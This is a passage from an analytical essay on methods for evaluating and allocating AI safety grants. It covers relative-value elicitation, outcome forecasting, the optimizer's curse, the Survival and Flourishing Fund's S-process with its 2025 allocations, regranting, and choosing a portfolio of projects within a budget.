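Pairwise answers often contradict each other. Suppose someone says that A is worth 4 times as much as B, B is worth 3 times as much as C, and A is worth 6 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times as much as C. One way to reconcile the answers is to spread the discrepancy evenly over all three on a logarithmic scale. A is then worth about 3.2 times as much as B, B about 2.4 times as much as C, and A about 7.6 times as much as C. Ratios don't work well for harmful projects, though. Sempere had planned to combine answers by taking their geometric mean, but ran into trouble when some participants gave a grant a negative value.

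Participants' estimates often conflicted between methods. Five people used both the app and the categories on all nine grants, which produced 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 of those pairs (42%), the two ranges didn't overlap. Each person had between one and six such conflicts. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the right answer, at most about 20% of the pairs should have failed to overlap, so participants were probably much too confident in at least one of the methods. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, though he admitted he might not have made clear whether people should estimate a grant's actual value or its average over many possible outcomes.

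After the discussion, Sempere found that participants' estimates mostly agreed, because their ranges overlapped. Overlap is a weak test of agreement, since a wide range overlaps with almost any other. One participant gave the Oxford grant a range of 0.1 to 1,000. Two others gave it 48 to 90 and −16 to 54, which overlap only between 48 and 54, and the person who gave the lower range thought the grant might have done harm. Many participants agreed that one grant accounted for most of the value and that several were close to worthless. Before the discussion, one of them had assigned 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant.

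The agreement might have come from shared knowledge or from social pressure. Sempere considered it a weak but positive sign of accuracy and suggested asking a separate group to estimate the same grants independently. His participants had also read a briefing containing some of his opinions, so they may have anchored on the same views before they started.

People disagreed far more in an earlier experiment, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, in which six researchers compared 15 very different documents. One participant valued the best document at over 100,000 times the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude), and another at about four trillion times (12.6 orders of magnitude). If a funder averaged their raw numbers, the result would mostly reflect whoever gave the largest ones.

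Sempere concluded that quick relative estimates might be useful for finding disagreements or for evaluating grants that nobody would otherwise evaluate. He calculated that the experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant, and that one or two people working full time could evaluate every grant in the effective altruism community. For important decisions, he preferred to write down the steps by which a grant was supposed to reduce risk and estimate each one.

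His own example shows both the strength and the weakness of that approach. He estimated the value of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which the Oxford grant had supported. He guessed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder in that case. He also guessed that GovAI would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The calculation should be:

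0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.16%

Sempere printed 0.081%, half the right answer. Also multiplying by the initial 50% gives that result, but the rise from 50% to 55% already takes it into account. He then replaced the guesses with ranges and reported an average of 0.52%, but his ranges give an average of roughly 0.05%.

The mistakes don't change Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity, because its budget was small and he priced the benefit in billions of dollars. Even at 0.05%, the prices he used would make GovAI worth between $500 million and $5 billion. But a tenfold error is easy to miss when nobody has a sense of what the answer should be. Readers can find these errors only because Sempere published every step. Nobody could check for errors in the same way in a participant's claim that the Oxford grant had 71% of the value.

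Later work has focused on better tools for estimating relative values. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* studies statistical methods for inferring values from people's comparisons. *Relative value functions* proposes storing the ratios as small computer programs that also record how uncertainties are connected. For example, if C and another theory project both depend on the same unproven idea, a funder may be very unsure what either is worth but fairly sure that one is twice as valuable as the other. A single number for each project would lose that information, but people need specialist knowledge and new software to write or read such programs. Better software also can't fix the main problem in Sempere's experiments, which was that people gave different answers when he asked them in different ways.

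### Forecasting what a grant would change

Another approach is to forecast something that anyone can later check. FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, did this for 18 AI safety proposals that it listed in late July 2026. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* uses the tool to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, an outside organisation or official will take a public action that requires real commitment and is based on the project's new work. The company defined a separate outcome for each project. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI systems, two leading developers or government institutes must document that they used its tools in official evaluations. For ControlAI, a campaign group, 250 parliamentarians must be listed as supporters of its statements.

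The tool made three forecasts for each project, assuming the donor gives nothing, makes a partial grant, or pays the full remaining amount. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

| Project | Full amount | Chance with nothing | Chance with partial grant | Chance with full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% |
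| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% |

The first $250,000 given to ControlAI would add 15 percentage points and the next $750,000 would add only 16, so the early funding would achieve about three times as much per dollar. A single estimate for the full $1 million would not show this drop in marginal value.

In its forecasts, FutureSearch also tries to separate the effect of a grant from what the grant indicates about the project's quality. Funded projects would probably succeed more often than rejected ones even if money made no difference, because funders try to pick good teams. Suppose 60% of funded projects reach their goals and 30% of the others do. A forecaster who imagines the project with money may report 60% and credit the grant with the whole 30-point difference. FutureSearch instead asks what would happen to this project with and without this donor's money,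 including what other funders might do in each case.

A donation can make little difference to a strong project's chance of success. The research group Timaeus had a 46% chance of reaching its outcome without the donor and a 49% chance with $589,000. In its notes, FutureSearch attributes the small difference to Timaeus's merger into Resolution, the new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. A donor who looked only at the 49% would have missed that their money added just three percentage points. The merger also makes Timaeus a strange entry on a list of open proposals, and a donor would need to check what the money would now pay for.

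FutureSearch warns that its table is not a ranking of merit. ControlAI has the largest gain, 31 points, but that is only 3.1 points per $100,000, while AI Safety Camp would gain 10 points from $50,000, or 20 per $100,000. The gains per dollar aren't comparable either, because signing up 250 parliamentarians is not as valuable as, or interchangeable with, getting other researchers to adopt two of a training camp's projects. A donor would still have to estimate what each outcome is worth, which the forecasts were meant to make easier.

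It is also easier to count official citations and signatures than to estimate their value. According to FutureSearch's notes, many organisations already use Transluce's tools privately, and the main obstacle to Transluce reaching its outcome is that they rarely say so in official documents. Transluce could therefore greatly improve how developers test their models and still miss that outcome. The AI Futures Project's two best-known reports don't count because it published them before August 2026. FutureSearch left out some projects, including community spaces and public awareness efforts, because no outcome of this type suited them. Among the invented proposals, B could easily be cited in a government report, while D might protect a model without anyone outside the company knowing.

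There is little evidence yet that the forecasts are accurate. FutureSearch says they won't resolve until the end of 2028. It also says its forecasting tool has beaten all leading off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions, but this is a seller's claim about its own product. FutureSearch compared the tool's forecasts for three of the projects with those of a general-purpose agent, Claude Code, given the same inputs. For the GPAI Policy Lab without a grant, the tool's forecast was 11% and Claude Code's was 28%. That 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points that $2.47 million would add, according to the tool. Claude Code found favourable evidence that the tool missed, but it also relied too heavily on ControlAI's claims about its supporters.

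Even in 2029, nobody will be able to check the most important numbers directly, because each project will have received only one amount of money and nobody will see what would have happened with a different amount. Across many projects, a funder could test whether outcomes forecast at 40% happened about 40% of the time. To test the forecast gains from funding, it could compare the winners and losers of a funding lottery.

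### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Even if each of a funder's estimates is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one is probably too high, because a project is more likely to rank first if the funder has overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen project's actual value can fall well short of the estimate.

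If three projects are equally good and the funder's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 equally good projects, it will be too high by about 2, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A funder with hundreds of applicants should therefore expect more disappointment than one with a handful.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ more, because the best project can then get the highest estimate without a lucky error. If the true values of three projects are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected an error in their earlier simulation. Their original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22.

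When a funder looks back at its grants, it should expect results below its predictions even if it chose well. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is excessive optimism about the chosen option. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and nothing else distinguishes the projects, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Funders can choose the wrong project when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative ones were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who considered only the well-studied charities and picked the one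 with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

The usual correction combines each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the funder would expect of a project before studying it. In 2011 Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, worked out the formula for GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The two numbers count in inverse proportion to their variances:

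adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the funder thinks proposals are worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. C's estimate is 5 with an error of 1, and A's is 4 with an error of 0.5.

- C: (1 + 5) ÷ (1 + 1) = 3.0
- A: (1 + 4 × 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 3.4

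A now ranks above C. If the estimates for B and D are as reliable as A's, B falls to 1.8 and D to 2.6. A funder with $600,000 would pay for A, then D, because the remaining money wouldn't cover C. Before the correction, it would have paid for C and D.

These errors are much smaller than the factor of nine that came from multiplying four rough guesses. For errors that multiply, GiveWell suggests applying the same formula to logarithms. Suppose true values typically differ from 1 by a factor of three and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of nine. C's estimate of 5 then shrinks to about 1.4 and A's estimate of 4 to about 1.3, so the estimates would give the funder almost no help in choosing a project.

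### What the correction does to speculative research

Under the first set of assumptions, C would need an estimate of 5.8 to tie with A's 4. Theoretical work will usually be penalized this way, because its benefits are far off and hard to estimate. A funder that applied the correction to everything might end up supporting only projects whose results it could easily predict.

The penalty can be extreme. GiveWell considers a claim of size X whose error is also X, with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. A funder should therefore expect less from an applicant who promises more without evidence. This is a good defence against someone who invents an enormous benefit, but a funder could misuse it to dismiss any project aimed at preventing a very large disaster.

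But speculative projects may also differ more in their true value, and titotal points out that the size of the correction depends on how large the errors are relative to that spread. If the funder thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, C's estimate shrinks only to 4.2 and A's to 3.8, so C ranks above A again. The two estimates are equal when the standard deviation is about 1.4. The funder therefore has to decide how much the projects' true values vary, and most of its disagreements about C are probably about that.

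The right adjustment also depends on the shape of the prior. In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting but argued that the normal and log-normal distributions are sometimes wrong. Both make extreme values very unlikely. If a few research projects are worth thousands of times more than the rest, as supporters of hits-based giving suspect, a very high estimate should be adjusted less than the simple formula implies.

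Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post and later ran Open Philanthropy, did not want to rule out such projects. In a comment on *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, a reply to his argument, he said he agreed with the title. In his view, the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies an opportunity nor shows that it is a good one.

A funder can also try to reduce the uncertainty by paying an independent theorist to examine C or giving C's team a small grant to test its central idea. If the error then fell from 1 to 0.5 and the estimate stayed at 5, the adjusted value would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 and C would overtake A. The estimate might well fall instead, in which case the funder would have avoided a mistake for little money. Projects with high but uncertain estimates are therefore good candidates for further investigation.

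Finding the numbers for the correction is harder. A former GiveWell analyst argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the correction works well for organisations with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of what happened, and that most philanthropists have neither. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the same bias in A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a product. A company can run many such tests and measure each result, but a safety funder can't look up how much its last 100 grants reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

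Funders sometimes apply a rough discount instead. GiveWell multiplies the benefits that studies found for deworming programmes by 0.13, according to titotal, because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. A safety funder could publish a similar discount for theory. It would be hard to justify choosing 0.13 over 0.3, but applicants could see the number and dispute it. If the funder also applied a full statistical correction, it would penalise the same weakness twice.

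A funder that relied on intuition instead of estimates would still face the curse, because the project it felt most strongly about would also be the one it was most likely to have overrated. Coverage Critic recommends looking for projects that seem good under several different models. Proposal A does fairly well on that test, since it came first or second here and under most of the scoring and voting rules. The case for C depends much more on whether the funder believes a single number, the 100 chances in a million that its theory would avert if it worked.

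## Giving several evaluators their own budgets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets each Recommender direct a separate part of the donor's money, so a project can win a grant with only one strong supporter. The fund calls its method the *S-process*, short for "Simulation Process", because software shows the donor and the Recommenders where the money would go under many arrangements before they settle on one.

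### How the S-process works

Each Recommender draws a *marginal value curve* for each applicant, which shows how much good each additional dollar would do. In 2021, Recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those two points.

1. Recommenders read the applications and draw their first curves.
2. They discuss the applicants in several meetings, with software that highlights their disagreements. They can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.
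3. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, draws a curve for each Recommender, which shows how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar.
4. An algorithm hands out the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. At each step it picks the Recommender with the highest value on Tallinn's curves, then gives the money to the applicant that this Recommender values most at that point.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

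When an applicant receives $1,000, it moves along every Recommender's curve, including the curves of those who gave it nothing. Recommenders therefore don't have to agree in advance on who will pay for what.

### A simplified case

This simplified case has two Recommenders, X and Y, who have $50,000 each, and two of the invented proposals, A (monitoring agents) and C (alignment theory). In the formulas, x is the amount a project has already received, in thousands of dollars.

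| | Value of A's next dollar | Value of C's next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender X | 6 − 0.03x | 10 − 0.05x |
| Recommender Y | 10 − 0.05x | 0 |

Evaluator X thinks the first dollar given to project C is worth 10, compared with 6 for project A. X gives C its whole $50,000 budget, because even after that C's next dollar would be worth 7.5 to X, which is still more than A's first. Evaluator Y gives its whole $50,000 to A, so each project gets $50,000.

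If the funder averaged the two sets of curves instead, A's next dollar would be worth 8 − 0.04x and C's would be worth 5 − 0.025x. The funder would get the most from the same $100,000 by splitting it so that the next dollar was worth the same in both projects, with $84,600 going to A and $15,400 to C. C would lose more than two-thirds of its money because Y values it at zero, which lowers its average. With separate budgets, C needs only one strong supporter because Y's opinion of it makes no difference.

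Separate budgets also prevent an evaluator from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. If X multiplied every value by ten, X would still prefer C to A by the same ratio, and each project would still get $50,000. A funder that averaged the raw curves would then give C $76,500 and A $23,500.

Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders work the same way. Suppose he values the next dollar X directs at 10 − 0.1m and the next dollar Y directs at 8 − 0.1m, where m is the amount that Recommender has already directed, in thousands of dollars. The $100,000 then splits into $60,000 for X and $40,000 for Y. As a result, C gets $60,000 and A gets $40,000, so Tallinn has changed the grants by judging the Recommenders rather than the projects.

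How much a Recommender gives each project depends on what the other Recommenders have funded. If X had $100,000 and were the only Recommender, X would give $87,500 to C and $12,500 to A. But if another Recommender, Y, gave $50,000 to A, X would give all $100,000 to C, even though X's opinion of A had not changed.

### The 2025 round

The fund's *tracks*, or groups of Recommenders, recommended very unequal shares of the $34.33 million total in 2025. Since 2024 the fund has run two specialised tracks alongside its Main Track. The Freedom Track looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power.

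| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Estimate before the round | Recommended | Average per Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.50 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.66 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.60 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none given | $3.58 million | not applicable |

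The Freedom Track's total was $14 million, three and a half times the top of its estimate. Recommenders in any track can support any eligible applicant, so this total doesn't measure the fund's spending on freedom. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the tracks together, while those aimed at neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million.

The Freedom Track recommended 17% of the funding in 2024 ($3.29 million of $19.01 million), according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Its share rose to 41% in 2025, although at least two of its three Recommenders, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, were the same. Tallinn may have trusted the group more, or its members may have seen more good uses for money. Applicants can't tell which explanation is right because the 2025 announcement gives the grants but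 not the curves.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, no round from 2019 to 2024 spent less than its announced estimate, and most spent more. The method makes overspending easy to justify because the curves show what the next million dollars would fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes some of that information for other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates the 2025 round with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller case and $1.21 million in the larger one. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 and $510,000. Which of the two should get more therefore depends on the donor's budget, and a single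 ranked list couldn't show that.

### What the average would have funded

The *Synthetic Mean Recommender* is a simulated evaluator with its own share of the money. It uses the average of all the Recommenders' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. Its choices for two research organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and FAR AI, differed sharply from the tracks' choices.

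| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

MIRI may have had a few passionate supporters while FAR AI was widely liked, but the Synthetic Mean's zero for MIRI is weak evidence of this. MIRI had already received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track, and the average Recommender may have seen better uses for additional money.

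The same thing can happen in the simplified case. If a simulated average joins X and Y with its own $50,000, it gives everything to A and nothing to C. It would have valued C's first dollar at 5, but X funded C before C became the average's best option.

Conflict-of-interest rules could also have caused MIRI's zero. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. In 2021 the rules barred Recommenders from funding organisations they had a conflict with. If that rule still applied in 2025, at most four Main Track Recommenders could have supported MIRI, and if the average counted their missing curves as zeros, it would have been lower too.

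About a third of the organisations on the 2025 list received money from only one track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean. Some probably had a single enthusiastic supporter, while others may have had several supporters who had better uses for their money once the first had funded the organisation.

An organisation's funding can also change sharply from year to year. MIRI received $54,000 in 2024 and about 30 times as much in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's funding fell from $1,146,000 to $289,000, even though the total round grew by 81%. Organisations' needs change, and other donors may have stepped in, but the Recommenders change too. None of the three Main Track members named in 2024 was named in 2025, so an applicant turned down one year could reasonably try again the next with the same project.

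### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund began offering some of its money as *matching pledges*, which it pays only if an organisation raises money from other donors. Applicants chose a rate between 0.25 and 4, which is the number of dollars Tallinn adds for each outside dollar. The outside money an organisation needs is therefore:

outside donations = pledge ÷ matching rate

FAR AI's pledge was $719,000 at a rate of 0.25, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million to claim all of it. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 and needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000. The 29 pledges totalled $8.83 million, and claiming them in full would require about $15.4 million in outside donations. Four organisations that chose the lowest rate account for almost 60% of the donations required.

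Accepting a pledge raised an applicant's evaluation because the algorithm included what the outside money would achieve. At a rate of 1, each dollar from Tallinn comes with one from other donors, and at a rate of 0.25 it comes with four. If those donors would otherwise have given nothing, the grant pays for twice as much work at the first rate and five times as much at the second. The announcement does not include the size of the boost.

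The boost is too large if the outside money would have arrived anyway. A well-known organisation may raise $3 million in an ordinary year, and a pledge to match that amount would add only Tallinn's contribution. Even donors who respond to the pledge may be moving money from another safety project. The fund would need to know what donors would have done without the pledge, and it faces the same problem of counterfactual impact with its own grants.

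Matching pledges also favour organisations that already have donors. The team behind C might do excellent work without knowing anyone who gives to alignment theory. It could turn down the pledge and lose the boost, or accept it and risk never getting the money. But the fund wants organisations to depend less on one donor, and a pledge gives them a good reason to look for others.

### Nine minutes per application

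In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the 2026 Main Round had more than 200 applications left after an initial screening, and that the fund expected Recommenders to spend about 30 hours on the round. That is about nine minutes per application, before subtracting time for meetings. Mowshowitz has always spent longer than expected, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. He thought the process was breaking down under the number of applications, although better software and AI tools had helped.

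The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires Recommenders to at least skim every eligible application, and most applications can't get much more than that. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz writes that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applicants in 2024 or 2025 and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. After his first round, in 2021, he said some organisations had received six- or seven-figure grants on remarkably little evidence.

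Personal ties matter more when evaluators are in a hurry. A Recommender who knows an applicant, or trusts someone who does, can form an opinion in minutes, while an unknown applicant needs an investigation that nobody has time for. People who know insiders are also more likely to hear about the fund and understand how to apply. But very close ties can hurt an applicant. In 2021 Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, and he believed this cost it a decent amount of money.

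The fund allows Recommenders to solicit applications, which in the 2026 round could bring in people from outside their social circles or reinforce those circles. Shapira (2026), a Recommender in that round, invited his newsletter's readers to apply in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Scott Alexander, a Recommender in 2024, advertised the round in *Open Thread 428* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and said he was helping to evaluate grants again. The Recommenders' readers are more varied than their friends, but probably still share many of their views.

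Tallinn planned to give $10 million to $20 million through the Main Track in 2026 and $2 million to $4 million through each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The three rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement have the same budget as the smaller tracks, but each has its own Recommenders. The fund expected to announce the Main Round's recommendations in September and the others by the end of November.

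Recommenders disagree about how well the process works. One who served in 2026 writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that it is slow and a bad experience for both applicants and Recommenders. They guess that its grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz accepts the specific criticisms but is still positive overall. Neither opinion is based on following up on the grants, so they mostly show how far insiders agree with the choices.

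### Rewards for asking for more

The shape of the curves rewards applicants who ask for a lot. By default in 2021, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. If Recommender X thinks C could use up to $200,000, the value of another dollar halves after the first $100,000. If C's team persuades X that it could use $400,000, the value halves after $200,000 instead. If funding stops when the value reaches half that of the first dollar, C doubles its grant by describing a larger project, even though the first $100,000 of work is no better.

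X could prevent this by bending the curve so that it stays high and then drops steeply. In 2021 Mowshowitz found that Recommenders did not fully correct for the effect, and that bending a curve to hit a chosen amount felt like cheating. Recommenders also had trouble putting their opinions into numbers. They should have believed that some grants were many times more valuable than others, but nobody entered differences that large. The curves mostly recorded an order of preference, but the algorithm treated the sizes of the differences as meaningful too.

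This mattered less in 2021 than it would now. The round had so much money and so few good applications that every Recommender, if given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant mainly had to seem better than leaving the money unspent. By 2025, Mowshowitz saw more high-quality applications than the round could support, so an inflated request was more likely to take money from another good project.

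### Waiting for someone else to pay

A Recommender can gain by hiding an interest in a popular project. Suppose Recommenders X and Y each have $50,000 and both want to give proposal A the $50,000 it needs to build a prototype. X would spend any other money on C, and Y would spend it on D. If both are honest, they pay $25,000 each for A, and C and D get $25,000 each. If X pretends not to care about A, Y pays for all of it, so C gets $50,000 and D gets nothing.

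Recommenders in 2021 could see the likely results before the final deadline, so they knew when a change like this would benefit them. Mowshowitz believed that he and the others had resisted the temptation. He also thought Recommenders who went too far could expect to be given less money to direct and not to be invited back. Those penalties work only if someone notices, which is difficult because a Recommender who has lost interest in A looks much like one who is pretending to have lost it.

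Separate donors have the same incentive, and usually no shared process to restrain them. According to Lightcone Commons, the new platform built on the S-process, donors want to give last because others may by then have funded the projects everyone likes. The platform splits a project's cost among the donors who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Two donors giving $900,000 and $100,000 would pay $45,000 and $5,000 towards a $50,000 project. A donor can still avoid paying by claiming not to want the project. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system a little, but that it would be obvious if they did.

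Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore fields they don't know, which should give them more time for each application. But it also changes their incentives, because they earn a 2% fee on the money they direct ($20,000 on $1 million) and nothing on money they persuade a donor to keep for next year. Its first round was due to distribute about $20 million, with recommendations by about October 23, 2026.

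### Letting one person decide alone

Some donors give individuals their own budgets to spend on grants instead of relying on a panel. This is called *regranting*, and the donation website Manifund offers it. A regrantor can act within days and support a project that would take months to explain to a committee. But nobody else has to compare the project with the alternatives, and two regrantors can each wait for the other to fund it.

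The S-process sometimes passes money to other grantmakers. In 2024 it recommended $530,000 for the ARM Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund. This lets Recommenders support many small projects without reading about them, but they give up control over which projects are chosen.

*Speculation Grants* are the fund's version of regranting. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses people called Speculators, who can approve a grant without waiting for the next round. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. A grant from a single Speculator also guarantees an organisation a place in the round. Recommenders can add an applicant without one, but they rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

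The fund subtracts the Speculation Grant from the amount the Recommenders later suggest. If they suggest less than the grant, the organisation keeps the full grant. A larger group later judges the same organisations, so the published totals allow a rough comparison of individual choices with a panel's.

In 2025, $6.15 million of the recommended money had already gone out as Speculation Grants. Seven organisations had received a total of $590,000 more than the Recommenders thought they should. In 2024, the excess was $850,000, also across seven organisations. More than half of that went to a lab at the Australian National University, which Speculators had awarded $480,000 when the Recommenders suggested only $32,000.

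These figures probably make the Speculators look better than they were. The excess for the seven organisations on the 2025 list adds up to the whole $590,000, so the total seems to leave out any organisation that got a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation, which would be the Speculators' clearest disagreements with the panel. The comparison also can't show who was right. In both years, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received much more from Speculators than the Recommenders suggested, and the Speculators may have seen something that two panels missed.

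Speculators may also be trying to predict the Recommenders' choices. The fund repays Speculators' budgets when a later round settles the grants. If the amount repaid depends on what the Recommenders suggest, a Speculator who wants to keep making grants has a reason to choose projects the Recommenders will like. The two groups would then agree more, but that would defeat much of the purpose of asking someone to judge alone.

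### When one supporter should be enough

Giving each evaluator a budget protects unusual projects, but it also lets the most mistaken evaluator act. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each take an action alone, the action happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea.

Suppose twelve Recommenders judge a project whose true value is −1, which means it would do harm. Each makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, so each has about a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. The chance that at least one of them does is:

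1 − 0.84¹² ≈ 87%

| Rule | Chance of funding a harmful project (true value −1) | Chance of rejecting a good one (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough to fund | 87% | almost none |
| One opponent is enough to block | almost none | 87% |
| The average must be above zero | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

If every evaluator has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides what gets funded. Averaging works best here because the Recommenders disagree only through random error. Wang's study of rejected conference papers suggests that evaluators often disagree this way, since a lone enthusiastic reviewer was no better a guide than a random draw.

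A single supporter deserves more weight when that person knows something the other evaluators don't, as the security specialist did about proposal D. The others may not be able to check the mathematics behind X's support for C, but they can ask whether X has seen a new result or just likes the team.

The harm that would follow if the supporter is wrong matters even more. If C fails, the funder loses some money and a few researchers lose some time, so one well-informed supporter should usually be enough. But if proposal B's tests would show attackers which dangerous tasks a model can do, a mistake would hurt people who had no part in the decision. X's enthusiasm isn't enough to decide whether to take that risk, however much X knows about testing.

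The S-process protects only weakly against harmful grants. In 2021, Recommenders' objections could remove a grant from the public list but not stop the payment. The Recommenders unanimously gave up that option because it would have hidden grants from the public and made silence look like approval. They could still persuade each other not to fund an organisation, and several organisations lost funding that way. Since then, Recommenders have been able to *disendorse* a grant publicly. At least two did so in 2025 for the company Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000.

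In 2021, Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values that everyone can see, with each of the others deciding how much weight to give those values. He also suggested first funding the projects that most Recommenders would fund if they were deciding alone. Nobody would then gain by waiting for someone else to fund those projects, and the separate budgets would go to projects that Recommenders disagree about.

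A funder could let each Recommender judge a project's benefits and support it from their own budget, but have the whole group judge any specific danger someone raises before paying out the money. The funder should require a specific danger because almost any AI research could help someone build a more powerful system, so vague worries would block too many projects.

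## From a ranked list to a portfolio

A funder can rank its proposals correctly and still spend its money badly, because the best set of projects it can afford may leave out the best project. In the voting example, five reviewers gave proposals A to D mean scores of 3.0, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.6. A funder with $600,000 could use those scores to choose in three ways.

| Method | Projects | Cost | Total score |
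|---|---|---|---|
| Go down the list, skipping what doesn't fit | A and D | $600,000 | 4.6 |
| Do the same with a list ranked by score per dollar | B and D | $500,000 | 4.4 |
| Compare every set the funder can afford | B and C | $600,000 | **4.8** |

Project A has the highest score but uses two-thirds of the budget, which leaves enough only for D. Ranking by score per dollar puts B first, with 0.93 points per $100,000, followed by D (0.80), A (0.75) and C (0.67). After paying for B and D, the funder has $100,000 left, which is too little for A or C. The best set is B and C, even though C has the lowest score per dollar, because together they use the whole budget.

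Mathematicians call this the *knapsack problem*. With four proposals, a funder can check all 15 possible sets by hand. Thirty proposals make more than a billion sets, but ordinary software can usually find the best one quickly. The loss from going down the list is also smaller when each project is a small part of the budget, so it should matter more to the Transformative AI Fund than to Coefficient Giving.

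The case for funding B and C assumes that no threshold applies, that the funder must pay for a whole project or none of it, and that scores can be added together. With the earlier threshold of 2.5, only A and B would pass. Together they cost $700,000, which is over budget, so the funder would pay for A alone and keep $200,000.

Many projects can also shrink. If A's team could do three-quarters of the work for $300,000, and that work were worth three-quarters of A's score, the funder could fund B and the smaller A for a total score of 5.05. Asking applicants what they would do with less money may help more than searching for clever combinations of projects.

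The shakiest assumption is that the scores can be added up, which treats each score as the total good a project would do. Reviewers may instead be scoring how much good it would do per dollar. In that case, the funder should multiply each score by the project's cost, and A and D would come out ahead of B and C, with 15.2 to 14.4. The result also depends on which score means that a project does no good. With $800,000, the funder could fund B, C and D for a total of 6.4, or A and B for 5.8. But if a score of 1 meant no good, the funder should subtract 1 from every score, and A and B would come out ahead, with 3.8 to 3.4.

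The reviewers' disagreement is also much larger than these differences. B and C lead A and D by 0.2 points, while the standard error of C's mean alone is about 1.3. Three sets are nearly tied, so the funder can reasonably choose among them by considering how the projects affect each other.

### Overlap, dependence and shared bets

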